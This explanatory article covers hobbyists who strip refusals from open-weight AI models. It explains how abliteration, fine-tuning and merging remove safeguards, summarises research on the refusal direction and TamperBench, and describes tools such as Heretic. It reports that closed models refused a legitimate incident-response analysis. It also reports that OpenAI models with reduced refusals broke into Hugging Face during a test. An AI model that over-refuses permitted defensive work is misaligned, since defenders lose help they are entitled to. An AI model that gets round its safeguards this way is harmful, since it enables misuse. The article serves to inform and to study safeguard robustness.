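# Hobbyists who strip safeguards from open-weight AI models

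## Open weights, refusals and which protections can be removed

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China and OpenAI, Google and Amazon in the United States have all published such models. Most of these models are trained to refuse certain requests, such as for bomb-making instructions. These refusals are one kind of safeguard, a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A loose community of hobbyists removes the refusals and shares the altered models, often under the label "uncensored". Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put the number of text models modified specifically to disable safeguards in the thousands. Some safeguards are in the downloaded file and others are on the developer's servers, and this largely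 determines which ones hobbyists can remove.

### What the file contains

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to compute the next piece of text from the text so far. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* likens them to knobs and dials in a machine. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the trained weights but not the training data or code.

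In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, the developer has the model predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments from a very broad collection of writing. The weights change slightly after each wrong guess. A model can't get good at predicting chemistry textbooks without learning chemistry, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this stage. They add that this knowledge is hard to remove later.

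A pretrained model continues text fluently but has not been trained to behave in any particular way. In post-training, the developer trains it further, on far less data, to answer questions, follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. According to WXXI News, the big AI companies employ large numbers of workers to teach models when and how to refuse, but some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that models refuse innocent ones.

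Post-training supplies a good deal of a model's practical skill, at least in long multi-step work, as well as its refusals. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, is a further post-trained version of the company's July model, Kimi K3, according to Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The architecture stayed the same. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of software agents working at a command line, rose from 13% to 65.7%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 67% for the new model in its own runs. A hobbyist who wants a useful model therefore has reason to remove the refusals and leave the rest of post-training alone.

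### Which safeguards survive a download

The company that makes a closed model keeps the weights. People use the model through a website or by connecting their software to it, and everything they send and receive passes through servers the company controls. This lets the company screen requests and answers with separate programs called filters, check who its customers are, watch accounts for misuse, ban people, and change the model overnight.

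Filters and access rules are not part of a model's weights. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who holds the model can easily switch them off. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) argues that access rules cannot apply to a model that is, by definition, available to everyone.

Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and for twelve days people could use it only through the company's apps and servers. The weights became public on 4 November, according to the timeline in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Until then, Moonshot could have cut off any user's access to the model. It can still ban users from its own service, but a banned user with enough hardware can now run a copy elsewhere.

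| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model after download |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Users can sometimes talk their way past them but cannot edit them | Present in the file, and they work until someone alters the weights |
| Dangerous material left out of the training data | The model lacks some knowledge | The gap remains, though further training can fill it |
| Input and output filters | Run on every request | Absent unless the person running the model installs them |
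| Identity checks and account monitoring | The company sees who asks what | Gone |
| Bans | The company can close an account | Gone, since there is no account |
| Patches and withdrawal | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies stay as they are |

Only the protections in the top two rows are inside the weights. An unaltered download still refuses, but without any of the outer layers that would otherwise back up its refusals.

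Leaving material out of the training data is the more durable of the two protections, but it has limits. Casper and colleagues report that filtering pretraining data can significantly reduce a model's knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons, and that the method seems to work best when developers filter whole areas of science. It does not make simpler tendencies, such as refusing requests, any more durable, and one attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. They also write that someone can undo any model's safeguards with enough additional training on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make doing so onerous. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rates such techniques for open-weight models as still immature.

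According to kv.by, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both training stages for the open-weight release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's internal test of recently discovered software vulnerabilities, the model without that data solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for the original and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3. These figures, which are Moonshot's own and reported second-hand, suggest that removing the data reduced the model's ability on these tasks but left most of it intact.

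### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website for sharing models). If evaluators had found the same fault in it, OpenAI could not have rolled back the copies people had already downloaded.

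The developer could have taken the file down, which would have helped somewhat. Casper and colleagues grant that a model becomes much less accessible once people stop serving it. But there is no reliable way to stop existing copies from circulating, and users can alter, host and share them where the developer cannot see, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help much, because nobody has to switch to it.

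Governments also struggle to control weights once they are published. Since 16 October 2026, China has required registration for the export of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models, but Inc. Russia reports that the rule does not affect weights already published, such as Kimi K3's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders and cannot be reversed.

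Developers also cannot change the protections in a model file after they publish it, so those protections have to hold against every removal technique invented later. A company that keeps its model closed can add new defences when new attacks appear.

### Jailbreaks, altered weights and models that never learned to refuse

News stories tend to run three different things together under "AI without guardrails".

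A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by posing the request as a poem. Jailbreaks work on both open and closed models. They do not change the weights, so the model still refuses the request when it is worded plainly. On a closed service, the company may also notice the jailbreak and train the model against it.

Someone with a model's weights can change the model itself, either by retraining it on examples of compliance or by abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal on which refusal depends. The altered model then answers harmful requests that haven't been disguised. The change is permanent in that copy and in any copies made from it, so people who couldn't have made it themselves can download the result. This threat is almost exclusive to open-weight models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* treats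 it as fully exclusive to them, but Casper and colleagues note that several experiments in this line of research used closed companies' own fine-tuning services, which let customers train a private variant. In those cases, the company still runs the service and can inspect the training examples.

Some open-weight models were never trained to refuse. Developers sometimes publish the pretrained version of a model alongside the finished assistant, as DeepSeek did with V3 in December 2024. The pretrained version has no refusal training to remove, but it is a poor assistant because it has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may produce five more questions or something that reads like a forum thread. It may even imitate a refusal, since the web now contains many chatbot transcripts. Hobbyists who start with the pretrained version have to do the post-training themselves, which they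 can avoid by stripping refusals from the finished model.

Researchers often report a compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A high rate under a jailbreak reflects the jailbreak as much as the model, while a high rate on an altered model describes the file that people download. A model that has only been pretrained can score high without giving a usable answer.

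### Fine-tuning, quantization and running a model locally

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a comparatively small set of examples. A hotel chain might fine-tune an open-weight model on a few thousand of the chain's past replies to guests until it writes in the house style. The same process weakens refusals when the examples are questions that the base model would refuse, each paired with a full answer.

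Quantization means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on a smaller machine. At 16 bits per weight, a common format for published models, the 27-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 family fills about 54 gigabytes, more than any ordinary graphics card holds. At 4 bits it fills about 13.5 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming PC. Each weight is then rounded to one of sixteen levels, which usually makes the model slightly worse.

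Running a model locally means running it on one's own computer, without a company's server. A journalist on a train with no signal could have a local model summarise her interview notes without anyone else seeing them. This privacy is a large part of the appeal, and it also means that developers cannot monitor what people ask these models, as WXXI News notes.

Size limits which models hobbyists can run on their own computers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, a hundred times as much as the Qwen model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, calls running it locally unrealistic. Users can get around this by running downloaded weights on rented cloud machines, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. Renting costs money, and the cloud company can in principle cut a customer off,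 but the model's developer still has no control over their use.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are months behind the best models, so their missing safeguards matter more than they would if the gap were years. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient because it counts a statistical near-tie as catching up. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

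In the newest figures, from 3 December 2026, Raschka estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of 93 days earlier, and that Amazon Ergo, the best American one, matched that of 177 days earlier. This lag grows by a day for each day after a model's release, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out 29 days before the estimate. Earlier flagship open-weight models show no obvious trend in their lag at launch, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

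The gap looks wider on tests that developers could not have seen in advance. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of it rested on private test sets or held-out answers. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, but its weights did not come out until a week later. The best models that people could download that day were 26 points behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), found something similar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's suite, which included non-public tests, put it about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

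Epoch suggests that open-weight developers tune harder for the public tests, which would make the gap look smaller on those tests. The LessWrong analysis notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers may reach open models through third-party hosts that serve them in degraded form. Epoch also points out that closed companies don't always release their best models, so the gap between open models and the best models inside the laboratories is probably larger than any public comparison shows.

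Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to eight months, depending on the test. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that Chinese models could fall nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and closed companies' defences against rivals who train on their models' outputs. The previous year's record gives no strong reason to expect that projection to prove right or wrong.

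These figures all concern the largest open models, which few hobbyists can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within an estimated year or less.

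## Who the hobbyists are and why they do it

Hobbyists are private individuals who deliberately weaken or remove the refusals of models that others trained, without being paid to do so. Some want a model that answers everything they ask, some enjoy the tinkering, and some object to refusals on principle. They use a home computer or a rented cloud machine, free software, and a published model that cost its developer far more than they could spend.

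People who only download altered models are a much larger group than the hobbyists who make them, and the most alarming anecdotes are about the downloaders. An NPR report carried by WXXI News describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Criminals can also use hobbyists' tools to alter models themselves. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic, a free program that removes refusals automatically.

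Most of what outsiders know about the hobbyists' motives comes from a few developers who write and give interviews under their own names, and who may not be typical. How people use the models also offers clues. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of more than 11,000 uncensored models, found that people used them for hateful text, malicious code and, in many cases, erotic role-play, some of it involving children. WXXI News reported that several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography. Sex is evidently a common reason for wanting these models, though nobody can see enough private use to say how common.

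### Cases at the edge

A fan of role-play might fine-tune an open-weight model on several thousand pages of fantasy dialogue so that it stays in character. Even if none of the training examples concern weapons or crime, the model's refusals may weaken, because further training changes the weights they depend on. The fan did not remove the safeguards on purpose, so the definition of a hobbyist leaves them out unless they notice the change and start advertising it. The model is not strictly an uncensored one either, but a stranger who downloads it could get the same answers from it. Intent helps explain why people alter models, but it is a poor guide to how the altered models behave.

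Safety researchers also remove refusals on purpose, but they do it to find out how well safeguards hold. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, an open-source tool that a research team built to simulate many kinds of attack on open-weight models. Because the team does this testing as part of its job, its members fall outside the definition of a hobbyist, although a hobbyist could use the tool.

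Money makes it less clear who counts as a hobbyist. Eric Hartford, a developer who published some of the best-known early uncensored models in 2023, received a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported. A grant for work that someone already does by choice and gives away doesn't make them a contractor, but a commission does, because a company that orders a model without refusals for its own product decides what to remove and who can use the result. The same person could do both kinds of work in the same month, so the definition is best applied to projects rather than people.

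Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells access to models whose refusals it has removed with a technique that hobbyists also use. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its slogan is that its AI "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers use the model through a web browser or by connecting their software to it. This makes Abliteration.ai's position closer to that of a closed-model company, since it keeps the controls that a hobbyist gives up by uploading a file.

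Abliteration.ai uses a few safeguards. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers can set up their own guardrails, and the company says it is working on preventing violence. However, it has no robust identity checks, and the German site Fame Systems reports that in regular use it stores neither prompts nor answers. The company argues that identity checks are bad at telling legitimate customers from abusive ones, and that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. Not storing prompts protects a security firm's confidential work, but it may also leave investigators with little evidence after an abuse.

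### From the first uncensored models to Heretic

In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a model Meta had meant for researchers, leaked online. Volunteers began building chat assistants on it for little or no money, often by training it on answers from ChatGPT. Those answers included refusals, so the new assistants learned to refuse as well. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford described deleting the refusals, and the answers he considered biased, from the training set of an assistant called WizardLM. He then trained a new version in about a day on a rented machine.

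People who ran models at home swapped results and advice on forums such as Reddit's LocalLLaMA. Role-play fans had reason to support removing safeguards, since refusals interrupted their scenes. Hartford named erotic role-play among the legitimate uses that refusals obstruct, and he listed "sexy stories", science and freedom among his reasons for making uncensored models.

Until 2024, removing refusals mostly meant retraining the model. Academic researchers then traced refusals largely to a single internal signal, which made possible a method called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". The word was in use by 13 June 2024, when the machine-learning engineer Maxime Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*. Labonne acknowledged that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but complained that they made models less flexible and responsive.

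Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer, wrote Heretic, a program released in November 2025 that automates abliteration. He had studied mathematics at Heidelberg, with philosophy as a second subject. He lived in Bhopal, India, and did AI research on his own, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*. He closely fits the definition of a hobbyist. Heretic searches for an edit that suppresses refusals while disturbing the model's other abilities as little as possible, so its users don't need to understand how the model works inside.

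Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to their report *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, which the Irish Times republished. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told them that the job had once taken "a more informed and persistent actor" and was now much easier for the average person. Weidmann said he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hobbyists now include a few people who write the tools and many more who only run them.

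They do this in the open. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives watched a demonstration of abliterated models, and one of them, Andy Ogles, said afterwards that the software was available on "kind of the black market". The websites that host the models and tools are not black markets, as NPR noted in the version of its report on WNYC's site. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep Heretic available even if such sites took abliterated models down.

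DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reports that Heretic's developer posted a farewell message and archived the project on 28 November 2026. He named no successor and left users to decide how to carry on. Police found him dead at his home the following evening.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford's bluntest argument is about ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so a model on his computer should answer when he asks. This assumes that owners may make their own tools do as they please, that a downloaded model is a tool like any other, and that a refusal is the manufacturer overruling the owner. Weidmann also compared models to tools, telling NPR that they are akin to search engines and that criminals use them because they are tools.

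Owners have wide freedom over their own things, but less when their choices harm other people. In the United States, drivers may not strip the emissions controls from their own cars, because other people breathe the exhaust. By the same reasoning, Hartford's argument still holds in most cases for a model that never leaves its owner's laptop. For example, a novelist who abliterates a model and uses it to write a murder scene harms nobody.

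But hobbyists also publish their models, and owning a computer doesn't settle what its owner may give to thousands of strangers. Hartford argues that responsibility passes to whoever uses the model, as it does with a knife, a car or a lighter. However, an uploader never meets the people who download the file, so he can't turn one away as a shopkeeper can refuse to sell a knife to a man shouting threats. An upload is also as hard to recall as a developer's own release, which the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes as potentially irreversible.

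Comparisons with a knife or a search engine also leave out the encouragement that abliterated models can give. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium that the US Department of Homeland Security supports, found this more troubling than the information they provide. Some of them responded to a plan to build a bomb with bubbly enthusiasm, and he imagined the effect on a person with no other company. Hunter was describing what he had seen, not an experiment on how people respond.

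Hartford also had GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write a reply to his post, which he published as *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The reply began with the risk of misuse. Hartford thought both sides had some validity, but that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct."

### Who decides what a model may answer

Weidmann objected to "this very small set of entities" that decides what is acceptable. He told NPR that this created a stifling intellectual climate in which he did not want to work. Hartford had made a more political version of the complaint in 2023. He thought that ChatGPT's alignment (the values and limits a model gets from training) followed American popular culture and law and leaned liberal. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserved their own model, and that people could build those models only by starting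 from one with no alignment built in. He called this approach composable alignment.

He was right that a handful of companies chose what most models would refuse. In 2023 many open assistants had copied ChatGPT's behavior, while today's open-weight models come from competing companies in China and the United States that do their own post-training. There are still few such companies, and some of their models' refusals have nothing to do with safety. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it would not discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. The argument in Weidmann's farewell message applies best to such cases. He expected AI to become a lens through which people see the world, and he argued that control over one's own model would become a matter of freedom of thought.

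Cultures disagree about only some of what models refuse, though. Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims mostly agree that models should refuse to help make nerve gas. Abliteration suppresses refusals in general, whether widely supported or contested, and it does not give a model a Christian or Muslim outlook. It also does little about political slant in answers the model was already willing to give. Hartford's method, which removed biased answers from the training data, targeted his complaint more directly.

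His plan also depends on somebody putting limits back. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media, but he thought it belonged with the companies that run AI services and should not be "baked into" the model. That is reasonable for a bank that builds a customer assistant, since the bank has every reason to add its own rules. A person who runs the model at home has no service provider, so nobody else can add limits.

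Weidmann's largest claim, made to NPR, was that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, that will "lock in power structure forever". Companies do run models with fewer restrictions than their customers get. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes how OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a test for which OpenAI had reduced their refusals. But removing refusals from an open-weight model doesn't give anyone access to the strongest closed models. Power spreads mostly when a developer publishes the weights, because a school, a newspaper or a small business can then run an unaltered copy for nearly everything it needs. Abliteration adds only answers to the requests that the unaltered copy would have refused, so Weidmann's claim supports open weights better than it supports his own tool.

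### Refusals of harmless requests

Hardly anyone denies that models sometimes refuse requests they should answer. Hartford's example was a novel like *Game of Thrones*, whose characters rape, torture and murder. When Anthropic released its closed model Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it turned down harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. Hunter told NPR that police might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. These complaints show that the problem is real, but not how often it occurs.

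Hartford went further and defended plain curiosity about how to build a bomb, arguing that the knowledge itself is not illegal. That depends on the country: in Britain, collecting information likely to be useful to a terrorist can be a crime unless the person has a reasonable excuse.

Critics mostly agree that models refuse too much, but they object to removing the safeguards. Gizmodo's report calls it reckless to fix excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. An edit that helps a novelist also helps people who would misuse the model. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, a modified version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse. Hobbyists could try to remove only some refusals. Abliteration.ai refuses to produce such text, which suggests that some selectivity is possible, at least for a company that runs the model itself. A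 hobbyist who publishes weights can also leave some refusals in place, but other people can then remove them.

People who complain about Fable 5's refusals also can't abliterate it, because only Anthropic has the weights. A biologist tired of those refusals can switch to an abliterated open-weight model, which will be weaker than Fable 5, or to an ordinary one, which may answer well enough. Abliteration is worth doing only for requests that ordinary open-weight models also refuse.

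### Defenders and the Hugging Face breach

The strongest practical case for models that don't refuse comes from computer security. Defenders have to read malicious code, imitate attackers and test their own systems, and a model may be unable to tell this work from an attack. Abliteration.ai's co-founder, whom reports identify only as Devon, said the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of Alice, criticises how easily people can now strip safeguards but agrees that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research.

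Hugging Face needed that kind of help in July 2026, after its AI-assisted monitoring detected an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents. Its security team wanted to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the material to leading closed models through their companies' servers. The companies' guardrails, which "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

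Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that the choice of model drew more attention than the attack. According to The Indian Express, David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wrote that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". He saw no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.

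GLM-5.2 was probably not an uncensored model, so its success here may not count in favor of such models. In its disclosure, Hugging Face named the copy in Z.ai's own account and mentioned no alteration, and the Indian Express reported none either. A company with Hugging Face's expertise could have changed the model without saying so, but nothing public suggests that it did. Its security team most likely downloaded Z.ai's ordinary release, with whatever refusals Z.ai had trained into it, and that version was good enough for the task.

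There are a few plausible reasons why it could. No outside company filters requests to a model on one's own machine, and Hugging Face's account doesn't make clear whether filters or trained refusals had stopped the closed models. Asking a model to read a log of a past attack is also a milder request than asking it to write a new attack. GLM-5.2 may not have been strict to begin with. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak for hacking.

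Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The breach is good evidence that closed companies' guardrails can get in defenders' way and that open weights are a useful fallback, but it's weak evidence for abliteration because nobody seems to have needed it.

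Other security work may have more need of a model without safeguards. In red-teaming, a firm attacks a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. This can require a model to write working attacks, which an unaltered model might well refuse to do. SC Media reports that some security firms see value in Abliteration.ai's tools for advanced red-teaming, while others would rather fine-tune existing models. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but a firm that does it in-house doesn't have to share the resulting model.

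Organisations that defend against cyberattacks can also register with OpenAI and Anthropic to use their most cyber-capable closed models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration doesn't help a team that hasn't signed up before it discovers a break-in, but neither does an untested uncensored model. Registration also gives the company some idea of who its users are, which it wouldn't have if anyone could download the model from a public website.

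Z.ai makes a broader version of the defenders' argument. When it announced GLM-5.3, it wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield" and offered to let the maintainers of open-source software scan their code with one of its models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also acknowledged it could not control how people modify the model once the weights are public. Abliteration.ai was selling its altered version of GLM-5.3 by September. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likened abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations found it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

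Devon's argument is persuasive where an ordinary model refuses a task that a defender has to do. But a vendor could meet that need by giving customers it has checked access to a model that will do the task. Hobbyists who upload altered weights also help attackers, who may have been hindered by the same refusals.

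## How refusals are removed and why this is hard to prevent

Hobbyists remove refusals mainly by fine-tuning a model, abliterating it or merging it with another model. All three methods work because training a model to refuse changes fairly little of what it learned in pretraining. Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove, or to leave the model with less harmful knowledge.

### Fine-tuning, abliteration and merging

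Fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance slightly changes its weights, or a small set of extra weights added alongside them, until it answers requests it used to refuse. A few harmful examples can be enough, according to earlier research that *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reviews. The model keeps most of its knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning usually puts a minimal "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Developers usually train refusals in by fine-tuning too, which helps explain why a little more of it can undo them.

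Of the three methods, fine-tuning takes the most skill. The hobbyist needs suitable examples, a machine with enough memory and some sense of when to stop, because heavy training can damage a model so badly that its answers are of little use, even if it agrees to every request. When Hossain and colleagues made one small model, Qwen3-8B, as harmful as possible regardless of side effects, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

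Abliteration needs no training and no examples of compliance. It suppresses the refusal signal and leaves the rest of the model nearly the same, although too strong an edit can make the model's writing incoherent. Abliteration takes little skill with a tool such as Heretic.

Merging combines the weights of two models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The models need to have the same structure, and they usually descend from the same base model. A hobbyist can merge a version that writes good fiction with one that has lost its refusals and hope to get both qualities. Merging requires no training, so it takes little skill or computing power, but the results are hard to predict. *AlignMerge* (2025) reports that simple merges often combined the weaknesses of both models, giving technical hints on harmful requests and doing worse on ordinary tasks. Merging can also strengthen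 refusals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that used it to restore safety lost in fine-tuning.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested merging a finished assistant with its own pretrained version. As the share of the pretrained version grew, scores on a test of toxic writing got worse until they settled near that version's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60% and 62% for one model. The paper concludes that such merges add no new risk, because the pretrained version is already public. This is convincing for knowledge but less so for usefulness, because a merge might keep much of the assistant's skill, which the pretrained version lacks, while losing many of its refusals. The argument also doesn't apply when the developer has published only the finished assistant.

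### The single signal and its corrections

As a model processes a request, it represents the text at each stage as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a particular pattern in these numbers, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the activations that harmful and harmless requests produced in chat models and found one direction that went with refusing. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but they largely stopped refusing when the researchers blocked this direction. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless instructions as well.

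Refusal can be removed without damaging a model's understanding of subjects such as chemistry or computer security because the two are not tightly bound together. Later work has helped to show how separate they are. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. A jailbreak could suppress the second while leaving the first in place, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

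Later studies found that a single direction does not fully account for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five independent dimensions in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of dangerous requests, incomplete questions, and requests for things the model can't do, such as having a body. Across eleven sets of requests, the directions for these refusals were clearly different, and a few pairs had almost nothing in common.

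Whichever of these directions Joad and colleagues strengthened, however, the models refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in about the same proportions. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models worded their refusals. The researchers describe this as a single control knob. Removing the safety direction was more selective, in that refusals on safety grounds collapsed but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories suppressed refusals more broadly.

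These corrections don't make abliteration much harder. A hobbyist mostly wants to get rid of refusals on safety grounds, and removing one direction still eliminates most of them. An abliterated model that points out a missing detail in a question is probably more useful than one that makes something up. Removing the safety direction took away mistaken refusals of harmless requests along with the justified ones, which may help explain why abliteration is so blunt. Joad and colleagues studied three models released in 2024 or earlier, the largest with nine billion parameters, and newer models may be organised differently.

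### TamperBench

Many research groups have tested whether refusals survive tampering, but they used different attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models the same way, and ran it on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to withstand tampering.

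The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless examples to see whether refusals weaken by accident. Six fine-tuned it to make it comply with harmful requests, and one disturbed its activations while it ran. Abliteration and merging were not among the nine. For each combination of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. The researchers set this limit because a ruined model can look dangerous in tests while being little help to anyone.

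They measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which another language model grades each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that comply more fully and are more specific and convincing. Each of the 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

StrongREJECT is a good measure of whether refusals are gone, but a weaker measure of how much the answers would help someone do harm. A score of 0.74 doesn't mean that the model answered 74% of the requests or that its answers were correct, and an answer full of confident mistakes can score well. The score also depends on the grader. Under malicious attacks, the ordinary Llama 3 8B assistant averaged 0.85 with one grader and 0.76 with another.

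The 0.74 figure also describes each model's worst result after a long search, and a hobbyist who tries once may do less well. But the choice of attack made little difference for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, which scored 0.82 to 0.85 on average across the malicious attacks and 0.86 to 0.90 in the worst cases. Accidental weakening from harmless fine-tuning was milder, leaving the Llama 3 8B assistant at 0.35 on average.

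All 21 models are small enough to run on a good home computer, and the largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters. The University of Waterloo's announcement was therefore generous in calling the 21 models "leading". Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two larger models, with fewer attacks. Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so size gave no protection up to that size. The benchmark provides little evidence about the newest flagships, but it covers the size of model that hobbyists can most easily alter at home.

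### Training refusals to resist tampering

Some defences are meant to protect models against harmful fine-tuning. In a method called TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates such fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive. Another method, SEAM, links harmful and ordinary abilities so that training the model for harm ruins it for everything else. Both methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model.

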